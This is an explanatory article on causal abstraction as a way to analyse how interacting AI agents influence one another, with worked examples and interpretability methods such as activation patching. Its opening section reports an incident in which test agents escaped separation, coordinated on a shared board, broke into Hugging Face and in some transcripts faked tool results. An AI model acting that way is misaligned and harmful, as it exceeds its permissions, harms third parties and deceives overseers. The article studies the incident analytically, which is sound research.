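# Causal abstraction as a way to explain how interacting AI agents influence one another

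## What would a causal account of interacting agents say?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a small causal model correctly summarises a much more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier applications to weather patterns, human brains and neural networks, which all have too many small interacting quantities for anyone to follow. Most of the work on groups of AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model. It reads text, picks an action, such as running a command or writing to another agent, then reads the result and continues. The open question is whether a short causal model can describe how such agents affect one another while leaving out the details that make no difference.

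In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of software-hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to join the attack. METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that METR describes as often unreliable. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief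 scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" because the AI agents that wrote it were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying.

A record of that size does not by itself explain the attack. Someone who wants to prevent another one needs to know whether the posts on the board drew agents in or whether the same agents would have attacked anyway. METR had little means of testing this. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model that METR could not query, so it could not re-run those agents with a post removed.

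### The parts of a causal model

A message is text that one agent produces and another receives as part of its input. An agent's policy maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action or, because language models choose their words partly at random, to a probability for each possible action. A language model is a neural network, which turns input into output through successive layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations.

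A structural causal model is a set of variables and functions for computing their values. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, makes the usual division between exogenous variables, which get their values from outside the model, often from a probability distribution, and endogenous variables, each of which has a structural equation that computes it from other variables. Suppose agent A posts a password whenever it finds one, and agent B logs in if A posts the password or if B finds it on its own, which B does in 3 runs out of 10. Whether A finds the password and whether B finds it on its own are exogenous variables, while whether A posts it and whether B logs in are endogenous. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another when changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second.

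An intervention sets a variable from outside, or replaces its function, and leaves the other functions unchanged. If an experimenter blocks A's post, B still logs in 3 times out of 10. Blocking the post differs from observing that A did not post, because the observation is evidence that A never found the password, while the block gives no evidence about whether A found it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* counts any suitably independent causal process as an intervention, whether or not a person carries it out.

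A counterfactual concerns one particular run and has the form "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) takes this form as the starting point for a family of theories. To evaluate a counterfactual in the example, we keep that run's random inputs, block the post and recompute the outcome. The post made the difference if B had not found the password on its own; otherwise, B would have logged in anyway. As the encyclopedia's *Causal Models* explains, a causal model entails answers to both sorts of question, but a table of correlations does not.

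The simplest definition of a cause, the "but-for" test, requires that the cause and the effect both happened and that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Kerkhove notes that most researchers find it too restrictive. For example, if two agents post the same password and agent B logs in with it, B could still have logged in if one of them had not posted it, so the test counts neither post as a cause. METR found teams of agents working on identical tasks, so this kind of duplication is not unusual.

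### Two agents, unrolled over time

If a causal model represents agent A's behaviour as one variable and agent B's as another, mutual influence creates a cycle in which each variable affects the other. The equations may then have several solutions or none. If each agent copies the other, any matching pair of actions is a solution. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, no pair satisfies both equations. Geiger and colleagues allow models with such cycles, but only models without them are guaranteed to have a single solution. Kerkhove's framework excludes cycles, and she concedes that it therefore cannot represent mutual dependence among agents. She suggests that adding time might help.

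It does, at least where agents take turns or act in rounds. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of language-model agents play ten-round games in which each agent chooses A or B. In one version the agents exchange a short, non-binding message before every choice. The causal model of such a game repeats the same few equations in each round *t*:

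- Each agent's message depends on the history up to round *t* − 1 and a random input.
- Each agent's action depends on that history, on both messages of round *t* and on another random input.
- The new history is the old one plus the messages and actions of round *t*.

Ten rounds give 40 messages and actions, and every arrow between them runs forward. Neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own, so no arrow joins two actions in the same round. A affects B and B affects A, only never at the same moment. (A policy can also enter the graph as a variable in its own right, which matters when agents choose strategies with one another in mind.)

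Here the experimenters know what text each agent receives, so they can draw the arrows from the rules of the experiment. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate them. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, similarly indexes states and actions by time but learns the arrows between agents from logs of their past interactions.

Unrolling also shows what an intervention affects. If an experimenter changes an agent's action in round 3, its partner sees a different history in round 4 and replies differently, and the changes continue through the rest of the game. The experimenter can hold the recorded history fixed and measure how a changed message affects the next choice, or can replay the game from the point of change. Lorè and colleagues did both. The first procedure measures only the immediate effect on one choice, which may fade or grow over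 ten rounds when the game is replayed.

### Correlation, influence and what carries it

Three claims about interacting agents are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the agents' behaviour is correlated, the second is that one agent's message changes another's action, and the third is that a particular internal variable in the receiving agent mediates that change.

Correlation is the easiest to find. In Harmony, one of the games, an agent earns more for A than for B whatever its partner does. Yet without messages, both agents alternated between A and B in 591 of 600 pairs running Qwen 2.5 7B, and in 73% of those pairs they did so in step, from both playing A to both playing B and back. This pattern alone doesn't show that the agents were coordinating, because two copies of one model that each tend not to repeat their own last action will stay in step for the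 whole game if they open with the same move, without either responding to the other. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that such a habit would fit their data, and that they did not run the variation (changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds) that could separate it from instability in the agents' strategies.

METR ran into the same problem with mailboxes, directories on the board where agents left messages for one particular agent. An agent created the first on July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set up an inbox. METR thinks this agent came up with the idea independently, because its recorded reasoning describes the inbox as a new convention. The first clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after that, when an agent opened another agent's inbox and then made its own on the same pattern. In a list of directory names and times, all three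 would look like one idea spreading. The opposite mistake is also possible. In its reasoning, the agent that founded the board described the newcomers as having discovered messaging simultaneously, when in METR's view its own posts had inspired them.

To show that a message changes another agent's action, an experimenter has to change the message and keep everything else fixed. Lorè and colleagues compared games with and without messages across four models and four games. Allowing messages cut the average rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, although 5 of the 96 individual comparisons went significantly the other way. But this comparison changes every message in the game and the history that follows from them, so the researchers also replayed recorded games with the history frozen and swapped only the current message. For Qwen, the partner's real message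 lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points relative to no message. For Granite 3.3 8B, it made no clear difference, even though allowing messages throughout the game had cut switching by 73.5 points. The latest message alone therefore doesn't explain Granite's drop in switching, and the researchers suspect that earlier messages, the accumulated history or the agent's own words do.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design, for agents whose language models refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Across 1,000 matched pairs of cases, the experimenters change a fact that only the sending agent has and keep the receiver's own context fixed. If the receiver's answer changes to match, the information can only have come through the channel between the agents.

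The claim about an internal carrier is the hardest to support. Lorè and colleagues looked for one in the activations of Qwen and a third model, Falcon 3 7B, during a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting though both do better if neither does). They averaged the activations that followed messages about mutual benefit, subtracted the average for self-serving messages, and so obtained a direction *d*, scaled to length one. Then they let the agents play afresh while removing that component from the activation vector *h* at every choice of action:

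*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

With the component removed at layer 22 of Qwen's 28, switching rose from 6% to 70%.

That is a large effect, but the paper does not compare it with the effect of removing a random direction during play, so other removals might be just as disruptive. The two sorts of message also favoured different actions, so the direction may encode "A rather than B" and nothing about cooperation. The paper claims only that play is sensitive to this component. To show that the component carries the message's effect, one would want to send one message while holding the component at the value it takes under the other message, and see whether the action follows the component.

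Finding information inside an agent establishes even less, because the agent may not use that information when it chooses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates what a network represents from what drives its choice, and tests what drives the choice by editing the agent's written reasoning. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action 9.6% of the time. Text in favour of the runner-up action changed it every time when the agent's preference was weak, but only 62.5% of the time when the preference was strongest.

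### The detailed model and the short one

For a single neural network, researchers already have the detailed causal model. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers know every weight and can compute every activation, but that this doesn't give them an understanding of the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) contrasts this with other uses of causal abstraction, in which the detailed model represents a reality that nobody can inspect. The detailed model is called the low-level model, and the smaller model offered to explain it is called the high-level model.

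For a group of agents, the low-level model contains every activation in every agent, every message and action, and every outside system the agents interact with. Researchers can record nearly all of this in a laboratory game, but the record of the Hugging Face incident was less complete. METR worked from messages and transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked.

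A high-level model of the incident could have just two variables, whether a working exploit is on the board and what share of the active agents join the attack, with an arrow from the first to the second. The timing is consistent with this model, since METR found that participation climbed from about 20% to over 90% once an agent had confirmed that it could read arbitrary files on a Hugging Face server. Other high-level models would change what counts as an agent. For instance, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when a set of agents can usefully be treated as one.

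Geiger and colleagues want such a model to be both faithful and intelligible. Informally, a model is faithful if, for each intervention it is meant to cover, its prediction matches what the detailed system would do. The formal definition also specifies how to translate states and interventions between the two levels. The two-variable model predicts that deleting the exploit from the board would have kept participation low, and that posting it six hours later would have delayed the rise. Nobody has tested these predictions, and there is some reason to doubt them. Among 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, METR's automated classification marked 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Omitting assignments does no harm if they resulted from the exploit, but the model is wrong if the coordinating agents would have sent them anyway.

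To be intelligible, the model should have few enough parts, described in familiar enough terms, that a person can work out what it predicts. A model that meets only this requirement is easy to build, but it may be what Geiger and colleagues call a "just-so" story, with no connection to how the system works.

Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, recounts a medical example from a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues that the later theory builds on. A simple model treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments then seemed to show that raising total cholesterol both increased and decreased the risk. Total cholesterol is made up of two types, LDL and HDL, which affect the disease differently. "Raise total cholesterol" can therefore describe many different interventions, and the result depends on which type goes up.

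"The agent received a message" has the same defect. In the frozen-history replays, a real message from the partner lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, while unrelated filler text in the same format raised it by 8.2. A high-level model with only a yes-or-no variable for messages can't predict both effects, so it needs at least one more variable for what the message contains.

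## When is a simple causal model faithful to a detailed one?

Checking whether a high-level model has all the variables it needs requires one rule for translating states of the detailed system into states of the high-level model, and another for translating interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gave a definition of faithfulness that later work mostly tightens or relaxes.

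### Translating states and interventions

Suppose two reviewer agents each send a score of 0, 1 or 2 to a third agent, the decider, which approves a piece of work only when both scores are 2. A low-level state lists the two scores and the decision. The high-level model keeps the decision but records only whether each score is 2.

The state map, τ, turns the low-level state (2, 1, reject) into the high-level state (yes, no, reject). The intervention map, ω, turns both "set the first score to 0" and "set the first score to 1" into "set the first variable to no", because the high-level model represents both scores as no.

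There are now two routes from a low-level intervention *i* to a high-level outcome. One can carry out *i* in the low-level model and translate the resulting state with τ, or translate *i* with ω and carry out the translation in the high-level model. Let *L*(*i*) be the probability distribution over low-level states after *i*, and *H*(*j*) the distribution over high-level states after *j*. The central condition is that both routes give the same distribution:

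τ(*L*(*i*)) = *H*(ω(*i*)) for every covered intervention *i*

Applying τ to a distribution means translating each state and adding up the probabilities of states that translate to the same one. The covered interventions usually include doing nothing.

The reviewers meet this condition if the high-level rule is "approve when both variables are yes". Scores of 0 and 1 both lead to rejection whatever the other reviewer sends, so the information that τ discards never affects the decision.

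Rubenstein and colleagues call a high-level model that meets the condition an exact transformation of the low-level one. Each model comes with a list of the interventions it covers. ω must be surjective, meaning that every intervention on the high-level list is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise the high-level model would include interventions that nobody could carry out. ω must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their translations.

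The order requirement matters, for example, when two quantities always cancel and the high-level variable is their sum. Without intervention, the sum is always 0. Matching distributions alone would therefore allow ω to translate "do nothing" as "set the sum to 0", and the high-level model would represent an untouched system as one that had been intervened on.

Rubenstein and colleagues proved that several familiar simplifications are exact. For example, in a model without cycles, one can drop any variable that none of the interventions being considered acts on directly, although the remaining random inputs may then be correlated. So a model of messages and actions can leave out every activation if it doesn't need to predict the effects of editing them.

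Averages can also work. Suppose *n* senders affect *m* receivers, and each receiver's output is a weighted sum of the senders' outputs plus noise. If every sender has the same total effect *a* on the receivers taken together, and interventions always set all the senders or all the receivers at once, then the two averages form an exact high-level model:

average receiver = (*an*/*m*) × average sender + average noise

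If one sender has more total effect than the rest, the same average can have different consequences depending on what each sender contributed. The share of agents that join an attack is also an average, so a model built on it similarly assumes that each agent matters equally.

Rubenstein and colleagues also show that a model with cycles can be faithful to a process unrolled over time, as in the previous section. Suppose each variable's next value is a weighted sum of all the current values plus noise that is the same at every step, and the process settles down. If every intervention holds a variable fixed for all time, a model of the settled values is an exact transformation of the process, and two variables in that model can each depend on the other. The summary "A and B influence each other" can then be faithful, but it doesn't cover what happens if someone changes a single message in round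 3. They stress that all these results depend on the list of interventions, and that a longer low-level list would make the transformations inexact.

### Closing the loopholes

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the definition with an election. Ninety-nine voters decide on a proposition, and the campaign for it can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, each vote and the total. The voters fall into three blocs of 33, and the advertisements affect all members of a bloc in the same way. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with a total for each bloc, and replaces the overall total with a variable for which side won. If the only interventions covered are running or pulling the advertisements, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one.

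The ban on intervening on a single vote matters because it isn't clear how ω should translate such an intervention. Making voter 3 vote in favour rules out a total of 0 for that voter's bloc but doesn't fix the total.

Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformation is too permissive, and they tighten it in four steps. Their first objection is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide any difference between models. If two unrelated models allow no intervention except doing nothing, and each gives positive probability to only one set of random inputs, then each model can end up in only one state. A τ that maps everything to the other model's single state makes each an exact transformation of the other.

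A uniform transformation has to work for every probability distribution over the low-level random inputs. Beckers and Halpern prove that this amounts to having one more map, τ′, that translates the random inputs themselves, so that the two routes agree in every single run:

τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)) = *H*(τ′(*u*), ω(*i*))

Here *L*(*u*, *i*) is the state that results from random inputs *u* under intervention *i*. Because *u* stays the same while *i* varies, the high-level model also gives correct counterfactuals about a particular run, at least for the covered interventions. Matching distributions alone doesn't guarantee this.

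The next objection concerns ω. In terms of agents, suppose that B copies A's action in one model, while in the other each agent acts on its own random input. The first model allows only interventions that set A's action, the second allows only interventions that set both actions to the same value, and ω translates one kind into the other. After any allowed intervention, both agents do the same thing in both models. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, so a model in which A has no influence on B counts as a summary of one in which B copies A.

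Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by deriving ω from τ. They translate an intervention by applying τ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no translation. For example, setting all 33 votes in a bloc translates into setting the bloc's total, but setting only voter 3's vote has no translation. In the copying example, "set A" now has to mean "set A" in both models, so the two models no longer match.

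Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every high-level state. Without this requirement, one could add a switch to the high-level model that τ always sets to "on", and the model could behave in any way when the switch is off. They call a relation that meets both requirements an abstraction.

The modeller can still keep awkward interventions off the list. A strong abstraction removes that choice. It must include every low-level intervention that has a translation, and every possible high-level intervention must be the translation of a low-level one. This can be too strict. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model gives an object's mass, height and velocity, and the high-level model gives its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone still leaves every combination of energies possible, so the derived ω maps it to a high-level intervention that changes nothing,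 even though a heavier object at the same height and speed has more of both energies. Leaving mass-only interventions off the list gives a sensible abstraction, though not a strong one.

Overlapping groups cause a different difficulty. Beckers and Halpern count the black pixels in the upper half of an image and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the image, so setting one count can restrict the other. Two team totals could restrict each other in the same way if some agents belonged to both teams.

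The last step, constructive abstraction, requires each high-level variable to have its own separate cluster of low-level variables, and ignores any left over. This may rule out few strong abstractions, because Beckers and Halpern conjectured but did not prove that, apart from technical exceptions, they already have this form. Constructive abstraction makes it easy to see which part of the system each high-level variable describes, and Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most common form in practice. The reviewer model is constructive, and so is the election model once both levels cover enough interventions.

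Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment of this kind can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. The election model merges 33 votes into one variable and then merges all vote patterns with the same total. The reviewer model uses only the third operation, merging the values 0 and 1.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* notes that there is no consensus on which of these definitions suits which situation, and adds a stricter one. Constructive abstraction compares how the two models respond to interventions. The stricter version also requires each high-level mechanism to correspond to a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. Researchers don't yet know how many useful abstractions would meet this requirement.

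### When no exact rule exists

Suppose the decider instead approves when the scores add up to at least 3. The pairs (2, 1) and (2, 0) both become (yes, no) in the high-level model, but the first leads to approval and the second to rejection, so no rule based only on (yes, no) can give the correct decision for both.

Suppose all nine pairs of scores are equally likely. Only (2, 2) translates into (yes, yes), and it leads to approval. The four pairs without a 2 translate into (no, no), and all lead to rejection. The pairs (2, 0) and (2, 1) share one high-level state, and (0, 2) and (1, 2) share another. In each of these two states, one pair leads to approval and the other to rejection, so any high-level rule gets one of them wrong. The best rule is therefore right on 7 of the 9 pairs.

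A rule with a random element can do better for some purposes. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a state map that loses information can make the high-level model probabilistic even if the low-level model is deterministic. If the high-level decider tosses a fair coin whenever exactly one variable is yes, the high-level model gives the right distribution of decisions both when nobody intervenes and when someone sets one or both scores to 2. For those interventions, it is an exact transformation in Rubenstein and colleagues' sense.

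The high-level model is no longer faithful once the list of interventions includes setting a score to 0 or 1. If the first score is set to 1, the decider approves only when the second reviewer sends a 2, which happens a third of the time. If it is set to 0, the decider never approves. Both interventions translate into "set the first variable to no", and a high-level model can't give two distributions for one intervention. Whether that matters depends on what the model is used for. Auditors, as the same paper notes, usually ask a limited set of causal questions, and a high-level model that preserves the answers is enough.

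### Measuring how wrong a model is

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far a simple model is from being faithful to a detailed one, rather than only judging whether it is faithful. Their running example is a climate model that summarises wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific in one variable each. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, the periodic warming of that ocean. The summary is useful for prediction but imperfect, as they think scientific models usually are.

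To measure the error, the user first chooses a distance between high-level states based on what they care about. A variable that doesn't matter can have a weight of zero. For each covered intervention and each set of random inputs, the user follows both routes to a high-level state and measures the distance between the two results. In the strictest version, the abstraction error is the largest of these distances. It is zero exactly when the high-level model is an abstraction in the earlier sense.

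α-abstraction makes the same separation from the start. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) describes it as allowing any τ that reaches every high-level state and using a separate error to measure how well the two models agree.

In the reviewer example, the distance is 1 if the predicted decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the interventions set both scores. The high-level rule "approve when both variables are yes" has a worst-case error of 1 because it wrongly predicts rejection for (2, 1). A rule that was wrong about every pair would have the same worst-case error. The first rule's average error over the nine pairs is 2/9, or about 0.22, which makes it look fairly good.

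Beckers and colleagues also propose a measure between these two. For each high-level intervention, they average the error over the low-level ways of carrying it out, weighted by how likely each one is, and then take the largest of these averages. The weighting makes unlikely cases count for less. For example, setting a room's temperature to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do that. For the reviewers, the average error is largest when one variable is set to yes and the other to no. If the reviewer who doesn't send a 2 is equally likely to send 0 or 1, the error is 1/2. If that reviewer sends a 1 only one time in ten, the error falls to 1/10, even though the decider and the high-level rule stay the same.

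Later work has not settled on one way to combine the errors. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, find that some earlier papers use the worst case and others an average. An average suits someone who wants to predict ordinary behaviour and can estimate which interventions are common. It is a poor guide if the agents choose the inputs, because an agent that wanted approval and knew about (2, 1) would not choose all nine pairs equally often.

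The choice of interventions can also affect which high-level model appears correct. The table shows the share of score pairs that three simple rules get right when the interventions may use all the scores or only some of them.

| High-level rule | Scores 0, 1 and 2 | Scores 0 and 2 only | Scores 1 and 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve when both variables are yes | 7 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Approve when at least one is yes | 7 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
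| Approve when the first is yes | 7 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

An experimenter who tried only scores of 0 and 2 would conclude that the decider needs both reviewers to be enthusiastic. One who tried only 1 and 2 would conclude that one enthusiastic reviewer is enough, and the data would fit that conclusion just as perfectly. Both conclusions are correct for the interventions tested, but it would be a mistake to report the perfect fit without listing those interventions.

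In the first column, all three rules are right on 7 of 9 pairs, but the last rule has no arrow from the second reviewer to the decision. A fairly high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the high-level model has the right arrows, even though the model may have been built to show who influences whom. Keeping 0, 1 and 2 separate would make the model exact again, but also larger, which may not be worth it.

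These figures don't show whether something outside the map also matters. If the reviewers also sent the decider written comments, and those comments were the same in every test, even a rule with a perfect score would give no evidence about the comments' effect. Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures of explanation quality on ten simulated systems, each with an agreed correct explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. The only measures that reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones were those that compared the effects of interventions, including interventions on variables the explanation left out. Their proposed measure does this and passed every test, in some cases with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

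The systems were idealised, and the researchers built the state maps by hand. The benchmark therefore supports checking a proposed explanation in this way, but it doesn't show how to find one for a group of agents. (An abstraction error can also serve as a training loss, so that a computer searches for the high-level model.)

If the low-level model is accurate and the high-level model is within some distance of an exact abstraction of it, the total error stays within that distance. Beckers and colleagues show that the error can be larger when the low-level model is only approximate, even if the high-level model abstracts it exactly. This is because two low-level states can be close together by the low-level measure and still have very different translations. In the reviewer example, changing one score from 1 to 2 is the smallest possible change, but it can turn a rejection into an approval.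 Outside the laboratory, where researchers have to estimate how agents respond to one another, a small error in the low-level model might therefore become a large one in the high-level model.

### Interventions that edit a mechanism

So far, every intervention has set a variable to a fixed value, but many changes that people make to AI agents don't do this. For example, an operator might install a filter that deletes passwords from whatever agent A writes. A's message still varies with what A has seen, and the filter doesn't replace A's policy with an unrelated one.

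The 2025 journal version of Geiger and colleagues' paper extends the theory to such cases. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, and a soft one replaces its function. The paper also defines an "interventional", which takes the old function and returns a new one, so the new function can depend on the old. The password filter is an interventional, and so is Lorè and colleagues' removal of one component from Qwen's activations.

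This generalisation is necessary because the information in a high-level variable may be spread over several low-level variables that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues give the example of an edit that fixes one digit of a number and leaves the other digits as the mechanism computed them. A hard intervention on the number can't do this because it would fix every digit. If the model had a separate variable for each digit, the edit would be an ordinary hard intervention on one of them. Similarly, two activations in a neural network may each mix two quantities. Rotating the coordinates can separate the quantities, so that an edit can change one without changing the other.

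The new class is too large to use without restrictions because it includes every way of turning one model into another with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for sets of edits that behave like hard interventions in two respects. Edits to different targets must give the same result in either order, and a later edit to the same target must override the earlier one. They prove that a set generated by edits with these properties corresponds to the hard interventions on some set of variables. Fixing digits meets both conditions, but flipping the value that a yes-or-no variable's mechanism computes fails the second, because a second flip restores the original value instead of leaving it flipped.

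The central condition has the same form as before, except that ω now translates edits of mechanisms. For the approximate version, the user chooses a distance, a probability for each intervention and a statistic such as the mean or the maximum. One special case is the usual accuracy score for explanations of a single network, which is based on interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of the underlying models because they had deterministic neural networks in mind. Applying their version to agents that choose words at random would therefore mean treating the random draws as inputs.

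Adding an instruction to an agent's prompt also edits its policy. The two conditions are a way to check whether this edit acts like setting a high-level variable such as "caution". If the order of two instructions on different subjects changes their effects, or if traces of an old instruction survive a new one meant to override it, the instructions do not act like hard interventions on separate variables.

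## How is a simplified account tested inside one neural network?

Researchers who study a single neural network usually copy part of its internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, rather than setting activations to made-up values. This is called an interchange intervention or, in many papers, activation patching. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look for mechanisms inside language models, gives the usual argument for copying, which is that the copied part only takes values it would take on some input. That isn't true of added noise or an arbitrary constant. The same operation works on messages between agents, but researchers developed it, and most of the objections to it, by studying single networks.

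### Swapping one part of a computation

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, *S*:

*S* = first number + second number

output = *S* + third number

The hypothesis is that some particular part of the network holds *S*. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
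2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of the part that supposedly holds *S*.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite that part with the recorded activations and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. *S* is now 4 + 5 = 9 and the third number is still 3, so the model predicts 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. An output of 6 would suggest that later layers do not use this part, and 15 would suggest that this part carries the final answer.

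One swap is weak evidence, though. Each number in this source is exactly 3 more than the matching number in the base, so a part that held the sum of the *last* two numbers would also produce 12, as 1 + 11. A less regular source separates the possibilities:

| What the part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 0, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
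| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 7 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 8 |
| The final answer | 15 | 11 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs on which the network's output matches the high-level prediction) / (all pairs tested)

This is one minus the average abstraction error, if a wrong output counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0.

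The score has to be compared with chance, because on a task with two equally common answers, a part that has nothing to do with the variable will still score about 50%. The choice of pairs also matters. If *S* is the same in the base and the source, the swap should change nothing, so an irrelevant part passes too. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out the most important pairs, so their benchmark fixes the pairs in advance. It also drops every example that the network gets wrong, so its scores don't help explain the network's mistakes.

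*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the accuracy compares only final outputs and ignores the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and graph. In the adding network, the part being tested might hold the first two numbers separately, with later layers doing all the addition. Copying that part would then move 4 and 5 across together, and the output would be 12. The account would score 100% on every set of pairs even though no part of the network holds *S*. To detect this, an experimenter has to look for a smaller piece that holds only the first number. If copying that piece gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the network had stored the two numbers separately instead of their sum.

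### Learning where to look

Early tests assigned each high-level variable to its own set of neurons and tried many possible sets. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that there are usually too many sets to try, and that a single neuron may contribute to several variables.

They illustrate the second problem with a tiny network that should output "yes" only when both of its inputs, *p* and *q*, are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

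*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs "yes" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that *h*₁ holds *p* and *h*₂ holds *q*. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying *h*₁ from the source run into the base run. In the high-level model, both variables are now 1, so it predicts "yes". In the network, *h*₁ is 0.60 from the source and *h*₂ is 0.94 from the base. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "no".

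The hypothesis fails this test only because of where the experimenter looked. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. Rotating it back gives two coordinates that equal *p* and *q* exactly. If the experimenter copies the first coordinate and then rotates the result by 20° again, the network outputs "yes", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for learning such a rotation. Let *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*) be a layer's activations on the base and the source, and let *R* be the rotation. The swap replaces *h*(*b*) with

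*h*′ = *R*⁻¹(*P*₀*R* *h*(*b*) + *P*₁*R* *h*(*s*))

Here *P*₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the high-level variable and sets the others to zero, while *P*₀ does the reverse. Several variables can each have their own block of coordinates and their own source. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also describes a leftover block for activity irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

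The high-level model supplies the target for training. Let *y*\*(*b*, *s*) be the output it predicts after the swap, and let *p*ᴿ(*y* | *b*, *s*) be the probability that the network gives to output *y* after a swap that uses *R*. The search minimises the loss

*L*(*R*) = −Σ log *p*ᴿ(*y*\*(*b*, *s*) | *b*, *s*)

where the sum runs over the training pairs. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the predicted outputs. Training changes only *R*, so the network's weights and the high-level model stay as they were. The experimenter still chooses which layer to search and how many coordinates each variable gets.

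The search looks for the rotation that gives the hypothesis the highest score. A high score therefore needs more checking, but a low score after a thorough search is fairly good evidence that no rotation of that layer isolates the variable.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* notes that the original work on these swaps didn't define the kind of abstraction they test. The paper defines it by treating the rotated network as an intermediate model that contains the same information as the original network. The high-level model must then abstract this intermediate model in the ordinary way, with separate coordinates for separate variables.

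### What the searches have found

One of the first applications was to a small network that receives four objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues tested the natural account, in which the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found a rotation with 100% accuracy, using eight coordinates for each variable. A direct search over assignments of whole neurons reached at most 60%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance. A rival account, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, stayed close to 50% in every layer. These figures come from the training data and are the best of three runs, so they may be somewhat too high.

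Their second experiment shows why a perfect score needs further checking. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". An account with one variable for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, scored 100% in layer 9. But they could then split the coordinates for "entails" into two groups, one for each word's identity, with 97% to 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them, much as an adding network might store 4 and 5 instead of 9. When they tried to find the first object's identity inside the "first pair matches" coordinates of the other network, the accuracy was only about 50%, which suggests that network stored the relation itself.

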